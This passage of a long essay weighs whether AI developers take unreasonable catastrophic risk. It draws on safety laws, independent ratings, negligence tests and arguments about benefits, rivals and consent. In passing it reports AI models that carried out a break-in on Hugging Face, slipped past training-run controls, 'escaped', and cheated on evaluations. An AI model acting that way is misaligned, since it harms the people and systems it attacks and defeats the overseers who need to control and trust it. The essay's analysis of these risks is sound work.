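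The table may also unduly favour the developers, because a limit on each person's risk does not account for everyone dying at once. The HSE has a separate guideline for accidents with many deaths, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Guidelines of this kind often reduce the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Under that rule, an accident that killed eight billion people could happen no more than once in 800 billion years, and even the superforecasters' estimate would be tens of millions of times too high. The HSE never intended its guideline for accidents this large. Still, a developer that relies on the third row of the table should explain why eight billion deaths in one event are no worse than eight billion deaths in separate accidents.

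### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect staff who report safety concerns. The framework has to cover models used only inside the company, which matters because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

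The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in this group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is also hard to break, so the law gives cautious developers a reason to keep theirs vague.

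New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause came close to a legal standard of care for AI, but the final version dropped it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework that meets set criteria. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that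 a company keeps for its own research.

None of these three laws sets a limit on the acceptable probability of catastrophe. Developers mostly set their own thresholds, and neither American law requires them to stop training when they reach one. An assessor can also check how much risk newer measures, such as Illinois's SB 315, allow and who decides whether a company has exceeded that amount.

Obeying these laws is therefore weak evidence of adequate care, though breaking one would be strong evidence of inadequate care. American courts generally take the same view of safety statutes. So does Dario Amodei, who wrote in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that AI companies should be liable when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation. Zvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance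 framework for SB 53 separate from the safety policy it actually works from. If he is right, the law can't enforce the policy that guides the company's decisions.

### What the independent ratings measure

Outside experts have tried to judge what the law leaves to the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven AI researchers and governance experts gave each company a grade in every area, and the institute averaged them. These are some of the grades for the five companies that the nonprofits sued in November:

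| | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | F | D- | D | F | F |

The last column is the most relevant to an accusation of risking catastrophe, because the overall grade also covers matters such as privacy and watermarks. The last column includes each company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring and its safety research. Reviewers called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

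The institute is not a neutral examiner. Under two of its 37 indicators, a developer can lose marks for not endorsing the institute's own 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence or for not answering its survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* names xAI among four companies that did not respond to the survey. Mistral, the French company that ranked last, objected that the method doesn't suit developers who let users download and modify their models.

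Small differences in grade mean very little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have earned a C+. The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. The evidence also stops on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and most of the year's pauses.

The reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the letter grades because an assessor can check each one without trusting the reviewers' judgment. They note that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. They also advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely.

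SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses on the safety frameworks. In July 2025 it rated five leading developers between 18% (xAI) and 35% (Anthropic), and called none better than "weak". In a fuller study, Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

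The low scores have several causes. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. On loss of control, Stelling and colleagues looked for precautions, but companies tended to describe open research questions. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. However, the study scored written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice than its framework suggests. The scores also reflect the presence of commitments more than their quality. The study is not fully independent of the Index, which grades frameworks under the same four headings, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

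Holden Karnofsky, who later went to work for Anthropic, argued against this kind of grading in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), before either study appeared. He thinks AI risk management could take decades to become as rigorous as it is in nuclear power, and that companies should meanwhile publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with software. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions.

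This is a fair reply to someone who expects an AI company to calculate risks like a reactor operator, but it doesn't excuse revisions that weaken the commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause near a danger threshold. A company may honestly weaken a promise because the old one was unworkable. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't distinguish an honest correction from a retreat unless the company publishes its reasons.

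### Why being the best of a group is not enough

Anthropic's defenders point out that it came first in both ratings. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs lost two barges full of coal in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these tugs' owners liable. He reasoned that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

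Competitors' conduct is better evidence of what is possible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%. No company could call those precautions impossible, since a competitor had already promised each of them. The gap between Anthropic's score of 34% and that 54% is therefore evidence that it could readily have done more. The gap between 54% and 100% is harder to interpret, because some of the missing methods may not exist yet.

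A newer comparison of the models themselves supports the same conclusion. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures how often models cheat to get a good score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer whose model cheats half the time can't plausibly say that nobody knows how to do better when a competitor's model rarely cheats. But OpenAI's low rate doesn't show that its training is safe enough, because a developer can do better than its competitors and might still lack a necessary precaution.

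Using competitors as the standard can also lower it over time. Several of the frameworks in the study measure risk relative to what other companies are doing. Suppose five developers each promise to be at least as careful as the average of the other four. If one cuts its testing, the average falls and the others may cut theirs, which lowers the average again. All five could keep their promises while the industry became less careful.

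### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers also took precautions in 2026 that slowed them down. An assessor can judge how much credit a company deserves for a precaution by asking whether the company acted voluntarily, whether it acted before something went wrong, what it gave up, and whether outsiders could check what it did.

| Precaution | Voluntary | Early | What it cost | Checked by outsiders |
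|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | No order, but heavy pressure after the July attack | No | Two weeks of that training; a larger run waited until 28 August | No public check |
| OpenAI pauses training and other work on its most capable models (September) | No order, but it followed another escape | No | Unclear | No public check |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Yes, after its own tests | Yes, before release | The planned October launch | No public check |
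| Anthropic pauses riskier training (August) | No order, but it followed the discovery of its models' break-ins | No | Several weeks of that training | No public check |
| Anthropic delays its next model (announced 30 November) | Yes | Yes | At least six weeks | No, though its prospectus mentioned a delay |

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Axios reported at the time that it applied to reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. GPT-6 Astra still began reaching customers on 3 September. The September pause was much broader. According to the Press Trust of India, it covered all other training, evaluation and use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models, after an agent slipped past the controls on a training run. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Stopping was the right response both times, but if a company stops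 only after an escape, its caution depends on something going wrong first.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra deserves more credit, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public could use the model. But OpenAI seems to have lost only several weeks of sales of an improved model, not the value of the whole project. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra was already out when Anthropic went public on 19 November.

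Something similar prompted Anthropic's pause in the summer. On 31 August, a month after disclosing its models' break-ins, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the best example of acting early. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision to move the first stage of training from November to January, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. The number of fixes is evidence of effort, but also of how many problems the systems had. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own use of one, according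 to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, so the announcement five weeks later was only partly new. But a statement in a prospectus is more believable than one in an essay, and even Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic did postpone something.

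Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about the essay, though, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and it had fallen the week before. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, and Anthropic has not stopped completely. The delay would therefore hardly change the trend line that Kokotajlo proposed as a test.

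Anthropic's conduct can also be compared with what its chief executive, Amodei, has proposed. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use their latest models to build new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic has started with an experimental wait of 14 days. If safety requires the longer wait, the company is falling short of his standard. He could answer that it is reasonable to make every developer wait longer even if it isn't reasonable for one to do so alone, but that argument is about competitors and doesn't make 14 days sufficient.

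### Weighing the burden against the risk

Judge Hand, who decided the tugboat case, later wrote the best-known test of whether someone should have taken a precaution. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. When a precaution would only reduce the risk, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm.

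A delay like Anthropic's can illustrate the test. Every input here is an assumption.

- *Burden:* $7.5 billion. That is six weeks of revenue at $65 billion a year, the rate that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August from an unnamed source. It is probably much too high, because the company went on selling its existing models.
- *Loss:* 8 billion lives at $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million, so this is low for the United States.
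- *Break-even reduction in risk:* $7.5 billion ÷ $8 quadrillion, or about 0.94 in a million.

On these assumptions, the delay is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of extinction by about one in a million. A much larger sacrifice, such as a year-long halt that cost the world $1 trillion, would break even if it reduced the risk by 1 in 8,000, for instance from 10% to just under 9.99%. Because extinction would be so great a loss, almost any precaution looks obligatory, and a developer could never take them all.

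But the formula requires the change in risk, which nobody can measure to one part in a million. The change might even be an increase. Suppose a delay has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 10 in a million, and a 40% chance of raising it by 20 in a million because a careless competitor gets ahead. On average the delay adds 2 in a million to the risk, and multiplying that by the same enormous loss makes the delay look like a terrible mistake. An accuser who uses the formula therefore has to defend the direction of the effect before multiplying it by eight billion lives.

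The burden also includes harm to people outside the company. If the delay held up a medicine and 7,500 people died as a result, valuing their lives at $1 million each would double the burden to $15 billion. That only raises the break-even reduction to about two in a million. But someone who believes that advanced AI would reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics by two in a million could use the same formula to argue that delay is negligent.

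Showing that one delay passes the test doesn't justify an endless series of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the standard economic rule, which is to add precautions until the next one costs as much as the good it does. Suppose the first six weeks of delay cut the risk by five in a million, worth $40 billion on the assumptions above, and the next six cut it by only 0.5 in a million, worth $4 billion. A careful developer would then take the first delay and refuse the second. To decide, it would have to know how it would use the extra time.

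The formula does help explain why companies might take too little care even if they calculate correctly. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, discusses firms whose assets would not cover the damage they could cause. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most that much, however many people die. For them, a $7.5 billion delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, about 8,000 times the reduction that would justify it for society as a whole. Competition also discourages delay, since a company that waits bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world.

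A company that fails Hand's test has been negligent, which is less serious than being reckless. The test is most convincing when precautions are cheap. Suppose that running OpenAI's existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack would have cost $5 million, and that such a break-in does $100 million of damage. The monitors would have been worth running if they reduced the chance of a break-in by more than five percentage points. This argument holds even if AI could never cause human extinction.

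## Testing the justifications for taking the risk

A developer may have a good enough reason to knowingly take a substantial risk. Companies and their defenders mainly offer three reasons: AI will save more lives than it endangers, a less careful rival would build it anyway, and people impose risks on one another every day without asking permission.

### Whether the benefits are large enough

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by Charles Jones of Stanford, presents the best-known economic model of this trade-off. In the model, a planner can adopt an AI that makes everyone richer but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The planner adds up the welfare of people's future years with and without the AI, giving later years less weight. The highest acceptable risk is the one that makes the two totals equal.

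The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Jones scores death as 0 and a year at today's standard of living as 6, because he values a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If γ is 2, a year can never score above 7, however rich people become.

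For γ = 2, the planner's total per person is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate and 0.02 combines a 1% yearly discount on the future with a 1% yearly chance of dying. Ordinary growth of 2% gives 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total is about 342. With a risk of extinction δ (delta), the planner gets (1 − δ) × 342 on average, which beats 325 only if δ is below 4.9%. Jones's results for other assumptions vary enormously:

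| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because it can't raise a year's score far above 6. Longer lives justify much more risk, since they directly offset the risk of death. In the last column, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. A developer that relies on this model therefore needs evidence that its AI would make people live far longer, and forecasts of economic growth aren't enough.

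Dario Amodei emphasises medicine in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His motive is easy to believe, but the forecast still needs evidence.

Jones also has a simpler model, in which the planner chooses how long to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a fixed risk of extinction every year. If γ is 1 and the risk is 1% a year, the planner should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner should switch it off immediately. Jones says he made up both risks. A developer that can't tell whether its own risk is closer to 1% or 2% can't use this model to justify going ahead.

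A planner acting for humanity doesn't make the decision either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a few people with exceptionally little aversion to risk may decide when to deploy such AI. It also questions whether we can infer what risk of extinction people would accept from their ordinary attitude to extra consumption. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks. So even if a chief executive has honestly weighed the benefits and risks for himself, the risk he accepts may be too high for everyone else.

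### Surgery, roulette and waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many of these dangers famous, has since written the most forceful argument for accepting them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he says that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He estimates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence stopped them from ageing. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years, giving people 60 in total, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

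Those limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because safety researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Still, a company can't cite him to defend releasing superintelligence as soon as it works.

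By his figures, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. Suppose that superintelligence would end all these deaths on the day it arrived. A year's delay would still save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A six-week delay would have to cut it by more than about 0.09 points. A company that thinks a year of safety research would cut its risk from 10% to 9% should therefore wait, even if it cares only about people alive today. Assuming that the deaths would end immediately also favours haste, because new treatments need trials and then time to reach people around the world.

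Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include them, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. These limits are easily lost in a summary. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his account of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026).

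If future people count, the loss from waiting is much smaller relative to the loss from extinction. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years (an invented figure). A century's delay postpones the benefits for 0.01% of that time, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. People who doubt that we owe anything to those who may never exist can object to extinction for another reason. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick explores the view that humanity is valuable in itself, which would give us reason to preserve it apart from any duty to create more happy lives.

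Giving the future more weight doesn't always make the planner in Jones's model more cautious, though. When Jones gave it more weight with γ at 2, the risk the planner would accept for unlimited wealth fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, that risk rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result again comes from comparing adoption now with no adoption ever. If humanity can wait and get the same medicine later, most of those generations lose nothing by the delay.

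The benefits defence fails if a safer course would bring most of the same benefits. Good evidence for such a course would be specialised medical AI producing cures nearly as fast as a general system could, or a record of safety research reducing the risk by enough to outweigh the deaths caused by waiting. Evidence that the risk stays the same however long developers wait would support the companies' defence. Amodei conceded part of the point in September, when he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, but "building it too fast is reckless". He and many of his critics therefore disagree about how fast to build AI, and listing the diseases it might cure doesn't resolve that disagreement.

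### The argument from rivals

Anthropic also argues that others will build powerful AI whatever it does, so a careful company should stay in front. To work out the counterfactual risk, or how much Anthropic's participation changes the total risk, an assessor needs to estimate how likely its participation is to change who leads, how much safer it is than the company that would otherwise lead, and how much risk it adds by making everyone hurry.

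Suppose there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's participation decides who leads, and that a catastrophe is 4 percentage points less likely with Anthropic in front. On average, its participation saves 20% of 4 points, or 0.8 points. If it also adds 1 point by speeding up the race, the net effect is 0.2 points more risk. The world would then be safer without Anthropic, even if it is the most careful developer there is. All these numbers are invented, and changing any one of them can change the verdict:

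| Situation | Chance of deciding who leads | Difference in risk | Saved | Added by speeding up the race | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 4 points | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| The company hardly affects the pace | 20% | 4 points | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| The likely replacement is much more dangerous | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| The company is unlikely to change who leads | 5% | 4 points | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |

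*Who would lead?* According to WPXI, Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If he is right, and Anthropic stopped tomorrow, another American company would probably lead, so the relevant comparison is between Anthropic and a company such as OpenAI. Amodei writes in his essays about authoritarian states building AI first, but Anthropic's departure alone would probably not put a Chinese company in front, because the other American companies would have to slow down too.

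The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that careless companies can succeed, in response to the objection that they are usually incompetent. Its page *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* notes that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and that Boeing's management played down a flaw in the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies remain giants. This supports Anthropic's premise that a careless company could win, although Yudkowsky and Soares reject the conclusion Anthropic draws from it.

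Nobody has good evidence about how much safer a company is than the competitor that would take its place. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic a third of a grade above OpenAI, but nobody knows how many percentage points of risk that corresponds to. The difference also can't be larger than the competitor's own risk. A company that says its leadership makes a catastrophe 4 percentage points less likely is therefore saying that its competitor would run a risk of at least 4%.

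The argument from rivals depends on a developer's care affecting the risk, so it is weakest if AI is either very easy or very hard to make safe. If almost any developer could build superintelligence safely, it matters little who does. The same is true if none can, and Yudkowsky and Soares's website argues that no team using anything like modern methods could avoid a catastrophe. It says Anthropic benefits because people are "grading on a curve". Amodei takes the position in between that the argument needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

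*Does it speed up the race?* Zvi argues that Anthropic's racing makes others race too, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Daily Sabah reports that by June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, but that doesn't show who was driving the pace. Plans from OpenAI or Google that cited an Anthropic release as a reason to shorten testing would be much better evidence. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is also a small test. If its competitors relax their schedules, its usual pace was probably pushing them, and if they don't, it may have been adding little pressure.

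The companies' history counts against the defence that rivals would build frontier AI anyway. OpenAI began partly as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic partly as an alternative to OpenAI. Each time, people who reasoned this way added another competitor. Both companies may have done more to improve safety practices than to speed up the race, but a defender has to show that, and not only that the race would have gone on without them.

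### Whether a company that believes this should demand a halt

A company that races only because others are racing should want somebody to stop them all. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, it should be "begging world leaders" to end the race. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a more detailed plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

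The companies can answer that people listen only to leading developers. This has some support. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman agreed almost at once and Elon Musk expressed support, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A philosopher making the same proposal would probably have waited longer for a response. But Jacob Coxon found a huge audience by leaving a leading company, and New York City's council took testimony from people who had left. Influence is also a reason to keep building only if the company uses it to get the race under control, so an assessor should look at what the companies have asked for.

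Anthropic's June proposal for a worldwide suspension applied only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reports that people widely regard this condition as nearly impossible to meet soon. Tech Trenches called the proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A company that sincerely fears careless competitors would naturally set this condition, but a company that never wanted to stop could set it too. The two differ in what they do to make the condition achievable.

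Some of what the companies have done since would help. In his September essay, Amodei asked governments to give AI companies limited exemptions from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards, and said that any deal with an authoritarian government must address secret cheating (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises the proposals). Antitrust law is a real obstacle because competitors who agree to slow down together may look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

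The two companies' proposals of 30 November differ in who would enforce them. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block the training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Such a law would bind Anthropic whether or not it still agreed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for shared standards, so that careful developers don't fall behind, and says the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's main proposed measure of progress relies on figures from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify.

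Neither company is asking for a general halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise. Asking for a slowdown is consistent with those beliefs, because he doesn't think safety requires a halt.

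Lifland disagrees with him mainly about time. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If each 60-to-90-day wait under Amodei's proposed law set American companies back by the full length of the wait, and China didn't slow down, a lead of six to 12 months would last for two to six models. In practice it would last longer, since other work continues during the wait and the export controls that Amodei supports might slow China. But if safety takes a decade, an American law can't provide enough time without an agreement with China.

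The argument from rivals would fail if a company rejected a deal that bound its competitors and that inspectors could verify. It would also be hard to defend if the company lobbied against a law covering every developer it says it fears. Amodei's promise to stop would be more credible if Anthropic said now what finding would convince it that AI can't be built safely. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether that finding has already been made.

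### Whether anyone has to agree

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save his passengers five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström acknowledges that the benefits of AI are far larger than five minutes saved. But the driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

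Even if the gamble is good for people on average, as the companies could argue, some people may lose by it. Suppose that superintelligence has a 70% chance of adding 20 years to everyone's life and a 30% chance of killing everyone. An old man with five years left could then expect 70% of 25 years, or 17.5. A young woman with 60 years left could expect 70% of 80 years, or 56. Their combined total rises from 65 years to 73.5, so an adviser who only adds up years would favor going ahead. The woman can fairly object that she would lose four years of her own expected life to lengthen someone else's.

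In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Frick defends an approach that gives weight to her objection. On this approach, an act that imposes a risk must be justifiable to each person, given their prospects beforehand. A vaccine can pass this test if it improves every child's chances, even though it will predictably kill a few of them. The AI gamble in the example fails because it makes the young woman's prospects worse.

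With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, however, both of them would gain enormously from the same gamble, and Frick's approach might permit it. Häggström doubts that most people value such long lives the way Bostrom's calculation does. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than name a figure, whether 95% or even 1%. That is a guess, but a survey could test it.

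Frick's test doesn't require anyone's permission. A rule of strict consent would, but it would also forbid ordinary driving and flying, since pedestrians haven't agreed to the danger from each passing car and people who live under flight paths haven't agreed to the planes. As Häggström reports, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that giving everyone a veto would effectively prohibit any project that affects many people, but that anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

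In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because drivers endanger one another and get similar benefits in return, and insurance pays many of the victims. Pedestrians are exposed to more danger than they cause, but they also rely on ambulances and deliveries. It is much less clear that frontier AI qualifies. Shareholders would receive a large part of the profits, while people who own no shares would face the same risk of extinction. None of the companies that testified in New York said it had insurance for such a catastrophe, and insurance could not compensate for extinction because no one would survive to receive a payment.

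The size of the catastrophe doesn't fully explain why AI should need more consent than driving. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the average person's yearly risk is roughly 1 in 6,700. If the superforecasters of 2022 were right about extinction, AI's yearly risk to each person is about 1 in 20,000, a third of the risk from traffic. With a 10% risk of extinction over ten years, AI would be about 70 times as dangerous as traffic. Anyone who argues for more consent based only on the danger to each person has to defend a high estimate of extinction risk first.

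A better answer is that the harm from AI could be irreversible. After a fatal car crash, the survivors can sue, demand a lower speed limit or vote for somebody who will build a safer road. People never agreed to cars in advance, but they have spent more than a century changing the rules that govern them. Extinction or a permanent loss of control would leave people unable to make such changes, so the chance to object later can't replace permission now.

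Some irreversible risks are too small to need a vote. Häggström wouldn't object to a risk of 1 in 10^30, and physicists switched on their colliders without a referendum. Bostrom could also argue that death is irreversible for the people who would die during a delay, and that they haven't agreed to wait. Many people think creating a new danger requires a stronger justification than leaving an old one in place. Someone who judges actions only by their results won't accept that distinction, and evidence about AI won't settle the disagreement.

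As a compromise, Häggström proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A majority can treat a minority unfairly, and the wording of the poll question could affect the result. Still, developers could meet this standard, unlike a universal veto, though none has yet. The Business Times reports that public concern and Democratic victories in November's midterm elections have made American safety laws more likely, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

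Any consent should also cover the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter", and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

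The claim that developers need no special permission would fail if well-informed majorities in many countries objected and the companies carried on anyway. Approval from informed majorities would be the best evidence for it. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If OpenAI means this, it should explain how society would decide, and not build superintelligence until society has done so.

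### Why a good excuse for one company can condemn the race

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers are in a race that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one of the more careful developers dropped out alone, the risk would rise to 10.5% because the others would gain ground. If all five slowed down together, it would fall to 2%. A careful developer can then truthfully say that staying in the race lowers the risk by half a percentage point, even though the five together are keeping it 8 points higher than it would be if they all slowed down.

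There is no contradiction here, because the developer is choosing only whether to leave while the others continue. But the least careful of the five can't use this excuse, since any of the others would be a safer leader. The developers that can use it are excused for taking part, but not for pulling further ahead than they need to or for skipping easy precautions, such as running the monitors they already have. They also share responsibility for the race if they could help to end it and don't.

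No one with authority over all the developers can use the excuse. When Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI, the company could reasonably object to rules for "just one company". The nonprofits that sued five developers in November want an order against all five, which would largely remove that objection among American companies. Congress could do the same by law. To defend continuing the race, the developers would then have to argue that China would overtake them all and that this would be more dangerous than the race.

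## A worked assessment: the November 2026 statement against Anthropic

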